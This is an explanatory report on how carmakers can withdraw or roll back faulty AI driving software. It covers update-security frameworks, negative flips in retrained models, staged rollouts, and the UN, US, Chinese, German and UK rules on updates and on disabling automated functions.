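A single broken control unit can still leave the car with a mixture of old and new software. Uptane does not guarantee that a group of updates will install completely or not at all, but its developers suggest a method called two-phase commit. A coordinating computer sends every unit a command to prepare the update, then sends the command to switch only after all of them have reported that they are ready. Each unit needs enough storage to keep its old version, and the method fails if the coordinator breaks down permanently.

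The maker may not know which mixture of software versions a car has. In an example from Uptane, the Director sends a second group of updates and the car never confirms them. The Director must then hold back a third group if it conflicts with any version from the first, because the car may still be running that version. Urgent rollbacks face the same problem. A car that has been offline in an underground garage for a month may not have the faulty version, and a rollback that fixes other cars could leave it with incompatible software.

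For control units without a spare slot, AUTOSAR advises makers to send the currently installed version along with the new one, so that the car has both. If an installer overwrites large files in place, it may be unable to undo the change, and the car will then have to download a working version. The rollback itself may also fail, and AUTOSAR's design has a separate error state for this case. After a successful rollback, the car must still verify that the old software is safe to start.

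Stored data can also keep a car from going back to the old version. An AUTOSAR package can change calibration data, such as a camera's alignment values, as well as programs. If the new perception model stores these values in a different format, the old model may misread them. Android's checkpoint solves this problem only until the commit. After that, the maker has to restore data that matches the old model or have the car calibrate itself again.

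The older software may also not support the car's current hardware, for example if a garage has replaced a broken camera with a newer model. The maker therefore needs to know about repairs before rolling back. Uptane's developers suggest that mechanics report replacements through a dealer website or by phone, partly because a new control unit signs its reports with a different key, which can look like an attack if nobody has reported the replacement.

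### When the last good version has a security hole

Cars also reject old software by design. An old version can have a well-known security hole and still carry a genuine signature, so an attacker would not have to forge anything to get a car to install it. To prevent this, Uptane attaches a release counter to each file, and the car refuses any file with a lower counter than the installed version. AUTOSAR's update manager likewise rejects a package older than the installed one.

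The lock also applies to the maker. Suppose version 10 of the lane-keeping software drove well but had a security hole, and version 11 closed the hole but introduced the false braking. Returning to version 10 would make the car safer on the motorway but easier to attack. If the maker raised the counter with version 11, however, the car will not install version 10.

A maker could avoid the lock by never raising the counter, but an intruder who broke into the Director could then install any old version. Uptane's developers advise against this and prefer that makers raise the counter only when it is critical that cars not return to earlier versions. Cars could then move freely between versions that differ only in how they drive. This helps only if the maker releases security fixes separately from new driving models, because an update containing both would keep cars from returning to the earlier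 model.

If the counter has already gone up, the maker can sign the old file again with a higher counter value. This requires someone to fetch the offline keys, and it restores the old code's security hole. A better solution is to build version 12 from the driving model of version 10 and the security fixes of version 11. The car treats it as a newer version, although it drives like version 10. Version 12 takes time to build, and engineers have to test the combination because nobody has driven with it before.

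The maker can prepare for a rollback by maintaining an approved fallback version of the software. Each time it fixes a security hole in the main version, it makes the same fix in the fallback and tests the fallback on current hardware. This applies to a whole fleet the idea behind Simplex, an architecture in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complex one. The maker has to pay for a second version that it hopes never to use, and must keep that version within the car's legal approval under rules such as UN Regulation 156.

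Without such a fallback, the choice depends on how the vulnerability can be exploited. If an attacker needs an hour alone with the car and a laptop, returning to version 10 for two weeks is probably the smaller risk. If an attacker could reach the whole fleet by radio, restoring version 10 is very hard to justify, and the maker would do better to disable lane-keeping until version 12 is ready.

### Better on average, worse at your bridge

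Programmers who fix an ordinary bug usually change a small part of the code and can work out what else depends on it. Retraining can change numerical weights throughout a model, so a model that learns to handle tunnels may also change how it sees bridges. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as

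NFR = P(new model wrong | old model right).

Suppose the maker tests both lane-keeping models on 10,000 recorded scenes. The old one handles 9,500 correctly and the new one 9,700. The new model may have corrected 200 of the old one's errors and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 450 and made 250 new ones, a negative flip rate of 250/9,500, or 2.6 percent. Its overall score is 97 percent either way. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) makes the same point with two updates that have the same net effect, although one introduces new errors in one case in ten and the other in three in ten.

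A rollback also causes flips. In the second case above, returning to the old model would repair the 250 spoiled scenes and spoil the 450 corrected ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the scenes contain, since one missed pedestrian matters more than many misread parking signs. The maker therefore needs a scene-by-scene comparison, and could reasonably refuse any update that spoils a scene from a fixed list of dangerous situations. Such a list can only include situations someone has already thought of or recorded.

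According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image classification, flips are most likely when a model learns additional categories. A driving model that learns to recognise electric scooters, for example, might start to misclassify some bicycles. The cause is a shrinking margin, which is the gap between the score for the right answer and the scores for the alternatives. When margins are small, a slight shift in the boundaries between categories can change an answer. Flips can also occur where the old model was highly confident, so retesting only the borderline cases is not enough.

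*No Universal Signal* tested whether signals available while language models run could predict which questions a newer version would get wrong after an old version had answered them correctly. No signal worked for every update. Language models, image classifiers and malware detectors are not driving systems, so their flip rates tell us little about cars. But a retrained driving model can also fail in cases that the old version handled correctly, and a maker would need good evidence from its own tests before assuming that its model does not.

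Training can reduce the number of flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes several approaches. In distillation, the new model learns partly by imitating the old one. An ensemble combines the answers of several models. Another method searches for the best model that stays within a maximum negative flip rate, which may be zero, though in practice it replaces this strict limit with a distillation term in the training. Developers can also keep the old model and have the system choose between the old and new answers case by case. However, imitating the old model can preserve its mistakes, and running two models takes more computing power, which is scarce in a car.

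Negative flips also undermine what drivers have learned about when to trust the system. Someone who has crossed the same bridge 200 times with lane-keeping on has good reason to trust it there, and may still be watching the road less closely the day after an update. If the new model fails at that bridge, its average score doesn't help this driver. A rollback can surprise drivers in the same way if they have got used to the new model's improvements. A notice that lane-keeping may now behave differently on bridges would therefore be more useful than one announcing "general improvements".

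### Running the new model silently

Before the new model controls anything, a maker can look for such failures by running it on live data with its output disconnected, as Sha and colleagues did with new control software in 1995. In this setup, often called shadow mode, the old model or a human drives, and the car only records what the new model would have done.

*Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation* (2016) describes a similar practice in general software, where several versions of a program run side by side on real traffic. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first company to explicitly propose the practice for mass-produced cars, as a way to select useful data. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that the human driver's decisions can serve as the reference. If the model would have braked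 hard where the driver kept going without trouble, the scene is worth examining.

This would be an excellent test for the lane-keeping fault. A cluster of unexplained braking commands under bridges would reveal the fault before any car braked because of it, and the test would cover real bridges in sunlight that engineers had not thought to include in a test set.

Silent running is less useful for showing what would happen after the new model acted. If the model would have changed lanes, the recording still shows how traffic moved around a car that stayed in its lane. The driver is also an imperfect reference, since people sometimes fail to brake when they should. And a model can behave well in the old software but fail in the new release. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traced false emergency braking to a communication fault between two chips, which made the neural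 networks run less consistently after one chip woke from a low-power state. Testing the new model inside the previous release could easily have missed this fault. The maker therefore eventually has to let the complete release drive some cars.

### How many cars to update first

In a staged rollout, the maker sends an update to a small share of its cars and widens the release if no fault appears. Uptane's Director is well suited to this because it already gives each car separate instructions. The maker has to decide how many cars to include in the first wave and how long to wait before widening the release.

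Suppose a fault appears with probability *p* per vehicle-day, meaning one car in use for one day. If the days are independent, the chance of seeing no fault in *n* vehicle-days is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, so

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. A fault that affects one car in a thousand each day therefore takes about 3,000 vehicle-days to find, which could be 1,000 cars for three days or 3,000 cars for one day. The table applies the rule to rarer faults.

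| Chance per vehicle-day | Vehicle-days needed | Time with 1,000 cars | Time with 50,000 cars | Faults in a fleet of one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | Under 2 hours | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days | 6 days | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years | 600 days | 1 every 10 days |

A small first wave is good at finding common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If 1,000 cars run for a week without trouble, the maker can be 95 percent confident only that the fault rate is below 3 per 7,000 vehicle-days. In a fleet of one million, that would allow up to about 430 faults a day. This may be acceptable if the fault is a brief, harmless warning, but if it is hard braking on a motorway, the maker should widen the release in several steps and keep monitoring after each.

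Tesla sent the faulty release to 11,728 cars late on 23 October 2021 and received 39 reports over the next two days that were or might have been related to it, about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a first wave of 1,000 cars would have produced about three reports, with a 96 percent chance of at least one. A first wave of 100 would probably have produced none, since the chance of at least one was 28 percent.

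These figures are not a daily fault rate, because Tesla mitigated the fault within hours, partly by disabling the braking function or restoring older software. Longer exposure would probably have produced more reports, and some drivers may have experienced the fault without reporting it. Tesla had already limited the release to a group with early access to its driver-assistance software, so the 11,728 cars were a kind of first wave. A wave less than a tenth that size would probably still have revealed the problem.

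However, three reports are less convincing than 39. Suppose, as an invented example, that owners of 1,000 cars normally send one complaint about unexplained braking over the same period. Three or more complaints would arrive by chance about 8 percent of the time, so an engineer might dismiss them. Among 11,728 cars, the normal number would be about 12, and 39 would clearly stand out. The maker can learn more from a small wave if the cars report every hard braking event automatically, instead of waiting for owners to complain. If only one driver in five reports a fault, a maker that relies on complaints needs five times as many vehicle-days, or about 15/*p*.

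The formula also assumes that the first cars resemble the rest. A thousand cars driven in Arizona in June can't show how the software handles snow. Volunteers for new software may also drive more attentively than other owners, or be more forgiving of its faults. A better first wave would include cars from different climates and road types, with different hardware versions, even if the results take longer to interpret.

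Releasing an update to progressively larger groups of cars limits the number of faults that occur before the maker can stop the release. If a fault affects one car in a thousand each day and the maker needs a day to notice it and stop the release, a group of 1,000 cars will have about one fault in that time, while a group of 100,000 will have about 100. The maker can easily protect cars that have downloaded the update but not installed it by cancelling the installation.

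Delaying an update carries more risk when the update is itself a safety fix. At the crash rates in the earlier lane-keeping example, holding the fix back from most cars for three days while the maker tests it on a first wave would lead to about 0.4 extra injury crashes if the faulty function stayed on. The maker can avoid those crashes, and still have time to test the fix properly, by first switching the function off in parked cars. Drivers then lose only the benefit of working lane-keeping during the wait.

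## What vehicle cybersecurity and software update regulations require

UN Regulation 155 covers cyberattacks on vehicles, and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Both took effect in January 2021 and are used in vehicle approval in Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU. Both rely on audits of the manufacturer's procedures. Neither has special rules for AI, but Regulation 156 defines software as digital data and instructions, which is broad enough to include the weights of a trained model.

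### Regulation 155: attacks

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, requires each carmaker to have a cybersecurity management system that covers a type of car from its development until the last one leaves the road. The maker must assess the risks, test its defences, and monitor cars continually after their sale, partly through the data and logs they produce. If a weakness needs a response, the maker must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the text does not define. At least once a year, the maker must report what it found and confirm that its defences still work. If an authority finds the reports or the response inadequate, it can withdraw the maker's certificate, and the maker may then lose the approval of its cars.

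An annex lists threats that every maker must consider. They include employees who abuse their access to the maker's servers, outsiders who break in over the internet, and attacks that stop the servers from working. The annex also covers abuse of the update process, such as forged updates, stolen signing keys, and attacks that keep a critical update from reaching cars. An intruder could take control of the server and remotely switch off a function that drivers need, or block the server so that the maker can't switch off a dangerous one.

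Before approving a type of car, the authority checks the maker's documents and tests a sample of the defences on a vehicle, focusing on the highest risks. Approval is good evidence that certain defences exist and passed those tests. It does not show how often attacks succeed, and outsiders can't easily find out because the annual reports go to the authority.

### Regulation 156: updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a second management system, for software updates. According to the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, the EU has applied the regulation to all new types of car since July 2024. Before sending an update, the maker must identify the cars that will receive it, check that it suits their last known hardware and software, and work out which other systems it could affect. The maker must also record the purpose of the update and confirm that it passed its tests.

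The regulation does not require cars to accept over-the-air updates. In September 2026, Toyota recalled about 10,000 electric C-HR cars in North America because a software fault could cut power during driving, and owners had to visit a dealer for the fix. TNW's *Toyota recalls 10,000 C-HR EVs that may lose power* (2026) points out that the European rules would have required such an update to be documented, but not to be available over the air.

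Regulation 156 adds several duties for makers that use over-the-air updates. The best known is that after a "failed or interrupted update", the car must be able either to restore the previous software version or to enter a safe state as defined in ISO 26262. The maker can choose either option, so the regulation does not guarantee that a car can restore its previous version.

A safe state may also be very inconvenient. According to a Volvo service bulletin (2026) for trucks in North America, a truck stays in "Safe State" after a critical failure of an over-the-air update, and its engine will not start until someone releases it with a diagnostic tool. The bulletin does not concern compliance with Regulation 156, but it shows what a maker may consider safe. This poses no danger to traffic when the truck is in a depot, but it is a serious problem for a driver at a remote rest stop in winter.

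The car must also have enough power to finish the update and, if necessary, to recover from it. If installation uses 30 percent of the battery's charge and recovery could use another 30 percent, the car needs at least 60 percent before installation begins. When an installation could affect safety, technical safeguards must ensure that the car is in a suitable state. If installing the update while driving may be unsafe, the maker must show how it will prevent the car from being driven during installation. Updates that require skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, can proceed only if a qualified person is present or in control of the process. This requirement could slow a rollback that changes how the car processes camera images.

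Finally, before an update is installed, the user must be able to find out its purpose, how it changes the car's functions, how long it will take, which functions will be unavailable during installation, and how to install it safely. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether it succeeded. The *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), which the Indian test agency ICAT based partly on the UN's guidance, notes that the maker may provide this information by any suitable means, such as a website or a letter. A maker that disables lane-keeping in an update could therefore meet this duty without a dashboard message, and some drivers would learn of the change only while driving.

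### An update that installs correctly and drives badly

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical lane-keeping function releases the model that brakes for bridge shadows. The car is parked with a full battery, the owner has read the notice, and the update installs successfully. The next day, the car brakes hard on an empty motorway. Does the duty to restore the previous version apply?

The wording suggests that it does not. Regulation 156 defines executing an update as installing and activating it, and requires the maker to tell the user afterwards whether the update succeeded or failed. A failed update here is one that did not install or activate properly. The requirement to have enough power supports this reading, because it includes possible recovery in "the update process".

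The most natural reading of the UN text is that an update fails when its installation is interrupted. ICAT explains in its manual that the duty exists so that cars can manage failed updates, and its examples are a power cut, a lost radio connection and a broken control unit, which all interrupt an installation. The manual is guidance for Indian testers, so it does not determine what the UN text means. One could still argue that an update which makes a car brake for shadows has also failed, in the ordinary sense of the word.

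Once the update has installed correctly, the regulation doesn't require the car to keep the old version or the maker to be able to restore it. The main protection against a badly trained model is an earlier requirement that the maker confirm the update passed "verification and validation procedures". These procedures must be appropriate, but the regulation doesn't specify how many bridges a perception model must pass under in testing, or how often it may brake without cause.

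If an attacker made the cars brake under bridges, Regulation 155 would require the maker to detect the attack and respond within a reasonable time. Regulation 156 does not require the maker to monitor how the cars drive after an update, so the maker has no equivalent duty under it when its own model causes the braking. Other rules, such as recall law, may still force the maker to act, but they do not ensure that a working older version is available when it does.

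A duty limited to interrupted installations is easy to define and test, since an inspector can cut the power halfway through and see what the car does. Bad driving is much harder to define, and a general duty to restore the old version could conflict with anti-rollback protection. A better rule might require manufacturers to have a tested way of withdrawing each safety-relevant update, but let them choose between rollback, disablement and a restriction.

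### Does a rollback need its own assessment?

Regulation 156 defines a software update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", including a change of configuration parameters. Read literally, this definition might exclude a return to an old version, and the regulation does not directly address the question.

It is much safer to assume that sending older software to a car counts as an update. The maker must record the configuration of approved systems before and after each update and check whether the change affects their approval. If rollbacks were exempt, as a literal reading implies, a maker could take a car out of its approved configuration without checking anything, because the software was old. An automatic return to the old version after a failed installation is different, because the maker already had to plan for it as part of the original update.

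The authority must also agree to an update that may affect compliance. Under the usual procedure, which ICAT sets out, the maker must seek an extension of the approval or a new one before sending such an update. If an update does not affect compliance, as with many bug fixes, the maker can document it and send it without asking anyone.

Software identification numbers help track software approvals. *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, an industry presentation (Zastrow, 2021), gives an example from Regulation 79, which covers steering. A car's steering software has the number R79SWIN 0023. When the maker develops a version that affects compliance, the authority extends the approval and the number becomes R79SWIN 0024. The number stays the same if an update needs no extension. Inspectors can read the number from the car to check that its software is authorised.

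Suppose version 10 of the lane-keeping software belongs to number 0023 and version 11 to number 0024. Going back to version 10 then also means going back to 0023. The authority has approved that configuration before, so the maker has a good argument for a quick decision, but permission is not automatic under the regulation. If both versions share one number, the maker can probably return to version 10 after its own checks. The table applies the same reasoning to other measures.

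| Measure | Is it an update under Regulation 156? | What the maker probably has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The car restores the old version after a failed installation | It is part of the original update | Plan and test the recovery in advance |
| The maker sends the older version later | Probably | Check compatibility and the effect on approval |
| The maker combines the old driving model with newer security fixes | Yes | Make the same checks and test the new combination |
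| The maker sends a package that disables the function | Probably | Check whether the approval covers a car without it |
| The maker changes a backend setting | Unclear | Ask the authority before an emergency arises |

The last case, a backend setting, is the hardest because it involves no new software, so there may be no "package" or "new version". But the regulation defines an over-the-air update as any method of transferring data wirelessly, and it mentions configuration parameters, so a maker could argue either way. This uncertainty is unfortunate because a backend setting may be the fastest way to disable a dangerous function, and a maker should not have to work out its legal status during an emergency.

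The maker must also assess whether an update disables any function that legislation defines. Continuous lane-keeping is optional, so a car can usually do without it. Automatic emergency braking is compulsory on new cars in the EU, so disabling it could mean the car no longer meets the terms of its approval, even if the braking software is faulty.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the 01 series of amendments to Regulation 156. *UN R156*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, records 42 votes in favour and none against. Such amendments take effect unless enough countries object within six months, according to a European Commission (2025) proposal on the EU's voting position.

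The amendments mainly concern identification numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). The original regulation sets rules for these numbers only where a type of car uses them. Under an interpretation that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the new series requires a number for every approval that the maker assesses when updating cars already on the road, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. This requirement should make rollbacks easier to manage, since the maker and the authority could see which approved configuration each car had. It does not make older versions available or extend the duty to restore them.

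Other UN regulations also need changes before the numbers can work throughout a car. A May 2026 proposal, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, covers braking, steering, driver assistance and automated lane-keeping, among others. It would let makers seek approvals that distinguish between the software of new cars and that of cars already registered. This could help a maker that wants to keep an older, stable version on existing cars while selling new ones with a different version. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that in February OICA, the international carmakers' association, had doubted that adding the numbers to each regulation was worthwhile, because doing so might create circular references between the regulations.

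The UN also publishes an interpretation document for Regulation 156, which helps authorities apply it consistently. A proposal from April 2026 would update the document to match the new series, but GlobalAutoRegs describes the document's guidance as non-mandatory. When delegates discussed an early draft in 2020, they agreed that it should not add requirements indirectly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2020). The guidance therefore can't close the gap over faulty software that installs correctly, so countries would have to amend the regulation or rely on other laws.

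Germany reported a case in which one authority certified a maker's management system and another approved its cars, which made assessment and enforcement harder. It proposed that the same authority do both, but British comments warned of huge consequences for makers that deal with several authorities. In September 2026, a UN working group was still considering how Regulation 155 should apply to the remote operation of automated driving systems, according to an agenda listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

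### The companion standards

The regulations state what a maker must achieve, while two international standards give engineers more detail on how to organise the work. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering, and the Vehicle Certification Agency considers it a close match for Regulation 155. One of its clauses covers how makers and suppliers divide their responsibilities. This matters if a supplier trained the perception model, because the maker may need that supplier to provide an older version or patch the model quickly. Only the vehicle maker can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so the maker cannot pass its legal responsibility to the supplier.

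ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), is the closest equivalent for Regulation 156. It covers the whole chain, from the organisation and its servers to the update package, the car's control units and the campaign that delivers the update. Manufacturers can use the standard as evidence that their procedures are sound, but the UN regulation does not require it.

Neither standard replaces the safety analysis of the function itself. *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* (Talasila, 2026) provides a checklist for assessing how an update affects the safety documents that ISO 26262 requires. The same analysis would be sensible before a rollback, because the rest of the car may have changed since the older version was last in use.

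### China and the United States

China's mandatory standard GB 44496-2024 has applied to new types of vehicle since January 2026. Like Regulation 156, it requires a management system, sufficient power, and either restoration or a safe state after a failed update. It is stricter about the user's role, requiring the user to confirm an over-the-air update before the car installs it. This protects owners from unwanted changes, but a car may keep faulty software for as long as its owner ignores the request. People inside must also be able to unlock the doors during an update.

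A February 2025 notice from Chinese authorities requires vehicle makers to file an over-the-air update with the authorities before sending it and forbids them to use updates to conceal defects. Filing gives the authorities a record of what changed and discourages makers from releasing unfinished driving software and repairing it later. However, an urgent rollback may also be delayed by the filing requirement unless the authorities handle emergencies quickly.

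The United States has no type approval. Makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no authority has to approve an update in advance. An American maker can therefore withdraw a bad AI model faster than a European maker whose rollback affects a type approval, but nobody outside the company has to check beforehand that the rollback will work. The authorities usually become involved only when there is a safety defect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) recommends that makers protect their update servers and the update process, but the advice is voluntary.

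### Who pays when an update causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Cars sold earlier remain under the old rules. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable, without proof of negligence, for injuries and certain other damage that defective products cause.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the matter was within the manufacturer's control. If the shadow-braking model is installed over the air two years after the sale and causes a crash, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the car was sound when it left the factory. However, the directive does not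 oblige manufacturers to supply updates, and a manufacturer may have a defence if the owner refused to install one.

A breach of Regulation 156 could also help an injured person in court. Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective, but a court must presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. In the shadow example, though, there may be no breach of the duty to restore the old version, because the installation succeeded.

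A maker that disables the function may still be liable. Someone might crash where lane-keeping would have helped, and argue that the car no longer offered the safety that people were entitled to expect. A court would probably consider how the maker warned drivers and whether driving with the function had become more dangerous than driving without it. An owner who only misses the function has no claim under the directive, since losing a convenience is not an injury or damage to other property. That owner would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

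## Who may order an automated driving function off, and what the vehicle must then do

Many authorities can take a dangerous driving function off the road before it causes a crash, mostly by issuing an order to a company, which then has to find a way to comply. If the company switches the function off by radio, the command may reach a car travelling at 110 km/h. Few laws cover what a moving car must do when this happens.

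### United States: recalls and the "make inoperative" ban

Under the federal recall statute, the maker usually decides whether a safety defect exists. Once it decides in good faith that one does, it has five working days to report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It can choose whether the free remedy is a repair, a replacement or a refund. If the maker denies that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate, publish an initial decision, hear the maker's objections and then order a recall. The maker can challenge the order in court.

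The recall statute does not let NHTSA switch off an automated driving function itself. The recall procedure suits a defect that can wait for months, but not a model that has just started running red lights. NHTSA recognised this problem in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, which listed cease-and-desist orders for imminent hazards among the new powers that Congress might grant.

The statute also limits what the maker can switch off. Manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair shops may not knowingly "make inoperative" any equipment installed to meet a federal safety standard. They may do so only if they reasonably believe that nobody will use the vehicle while the equipment is off, except for testing during maintenance or repair. The wording covers a maker that disables equipment remotely, although lawmakers were thinking of mechanics who disconnect parts.

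When Tesla disabled automatic emergency braking on some faulty cars in October 2021, no federal standard required the function, so the ban on disabling required safety equipment did not apply. That will change for new cars and light trucks from September 2029, when Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, begins to require the function. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and must brake automatically at up to 90 mph if such a crash is imminent. Two further tests check for false braking by driving the car over a steel plate and between two parked cars, but a car that passes both could still brake for other false triggers, such as the shadow of a bridge.

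Suppose a car built in 2030 has this fault. Read literally, the ban prevents the maker from disabling emergency braking while owners keep driving, even if the function has become more dangerous than useful. Restricting it to low speeds wouldn't avoid the ban, because the standard also covers motorway speeds. The maker could restore an older version that meets the standard, since the equipment would still work. It could also ask owners not to drive until a fix arrives, but to rely on the exception it would need good reason to believe they would comply.

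The law therefore favours rollback over disablement here, and a maker without a usable older version is in a difficult position. But the statute allows NHTSA to create exemptions by regulation if they are consistent with safety. An exemption for short, documented shutdowns of faulty equipment would be sensible, and the agency would do better to write it before 2029 than during an emergency.

The ban restricts makers of driverless cars less, because no federal standard requires an automated driving system. But if the same AI model also provides the compulsory emergency braking, the maker can't disable it and let someone drive the car manually. The maker would have to keep the car off the road or provide emergency braking in some other way.

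### California: suspending a permit and clearing an area

In California, companies need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test and deploy driverless cars, and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers in them. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if the cars endanger the public, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, and it doesn't have to prove a defect under federal law first.

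A suspension is quick but crude, because it withdraws working cars along with faulty ones. Newer regulations let the DMV restrict a permit instead, for example by limiting the fleet's size, operating area, speed, or the weather it can drive in. If the cars misread flooded roads, the department could ban them from driving in heavy rain and let the service continue in other weather.

Since July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has also let emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking out an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, and the cars may take much longer to leave if fire engines have blocked the exits.

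This is better during a fire than a shutdown, which could leave cars blocking the fire engines. However, it only works if the driving software can still be trusted, because sending cars with faulty software across the city may spread the danger.

### Germany: a supervisor who can deactivate the car

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it from outside and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor must deactivate the driving function promptly if the vehicle signals that this is necessary.

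When an automated driving function is deactivated, German law requires the vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which means stopping in the safest possible place and switching on its hazard lights, with due regard for traffic. Deactivation therefore starts a final manoeuvre rather than immediately cutting power to the driving computer. The vehicle must also refuse a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

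This protects passengers from a badly timed command, but it works only if the vehicle can still find a safe place to stop, which it may not be able to do if the perception model is faulty.

The vehicle must also enter the minimal risk condition if it loses its radio connection to the supervisor. Without this rule, a vehicle could keep driving when nobody could deactivate it. But a mobile network failure could then stop every driverless vehicle in a district at about the same time.

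### United Kingdom: suspending an authorisation

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorises vehicles that can safely drive themselves, and a company takes responsibility for how each one drives. The secretary can later suspend or withdraw the authorisation, or vary it, for example to narrow the places and circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself, much like California's restrictions. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody has yet tested these powers on a large fleet.

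A suspension changes the car's legal status but not its software. This matters for private owners because the Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised system drives. If the authorisation lapsed while the system was running, that person could probably lose the protection without knowing it. The company would need to warn drivers and block new activations when the suspension took effect, and let any car already driving itself hand over control or stop safely.

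The table compares the powers.

| Place | Who can intervene | Who receives the instruction | What it requires of a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NHTSA, by ordering a recall | The maker | Nothing specific |
| California | The DMV, by suspending or restricting a permit | The permit holder | Nothing specific in the suspension power |
| California | Emergency officials, by marking out an area | The company running the cars | To leave or avoid the area |
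| Germany | The technical supervisor | The vehicle | To stop in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on |
| United Kingdom | The transport secretary | The company responsible for the vehicle | Nothing specific in the suspension power |

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose to put into national law, while UN Regulation 185 is binding in the countries that apply it, which are likely to include Japan and the members of the EU.

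Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. In the United States, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes a slower route, in which each country decides through its own procedures how much of the global text to adopt.

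Both texts rely more on the maker's safety case than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global text set no numerical performance limits but did include the sweeping requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

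The rules also bar systems that learn while in use. A maker can collect data from its cars and train a new model on it, but a car may not retrain its own model on the road. Fixed models make faults much easier to manage, because a fault that engineers reproduce in one car probably exists in every car with the same software and hardware. If each car retrained its own model, no two would behave quite alike, and restoring "version 10" would have no clear meaning.

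When a system can't continue, it must fall back to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. The regulation doesn't specify where the car should end up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance gives examples ranging from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a separate proposal from SAE International would clarify that a system leaving its approved conditions must aim for a safe place and obey traffic rules, whether or not it has a human to fall back on. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

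GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's new mandatory standard requires a car with a Level 3 system to be capable of changing lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre it performs when the human fails to take over. This makes it possible, though not certain, that the car will reach the shoulder. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

### When a maker finds a fault in service

Suppose a robotaxi company finds that its perception model sometimes misses stationary lorries at dusk. Under the UN rules, the company must already have a safety management system covering the whole life of the driving system, and must monitor how its cars perform. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, makers must also report "critical" and "significant" occurrences to the authorities.

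The company may have to report the fault even if no car has crashed, because performance problems that create an unreasonable risk are also reportable. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these problems include limitations that affect the system's ability to drive in its declared conditions and exceed the expected variation in performance. Failing to detect a lorry at dusk would almost certainly qualify if the company had declared the system fit to drive at dusk.

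The fault also undermines the safety case. If the company argued that its cars reliably detect stationary vehicles in all permitted light, that claim is now false. The company could correct the model, or stop the cars from driving themselves at dusk and revise the safety case to match. A corrected model would have to go through the update procedures of UN Regulation 156, and national recall laws would apply separately.

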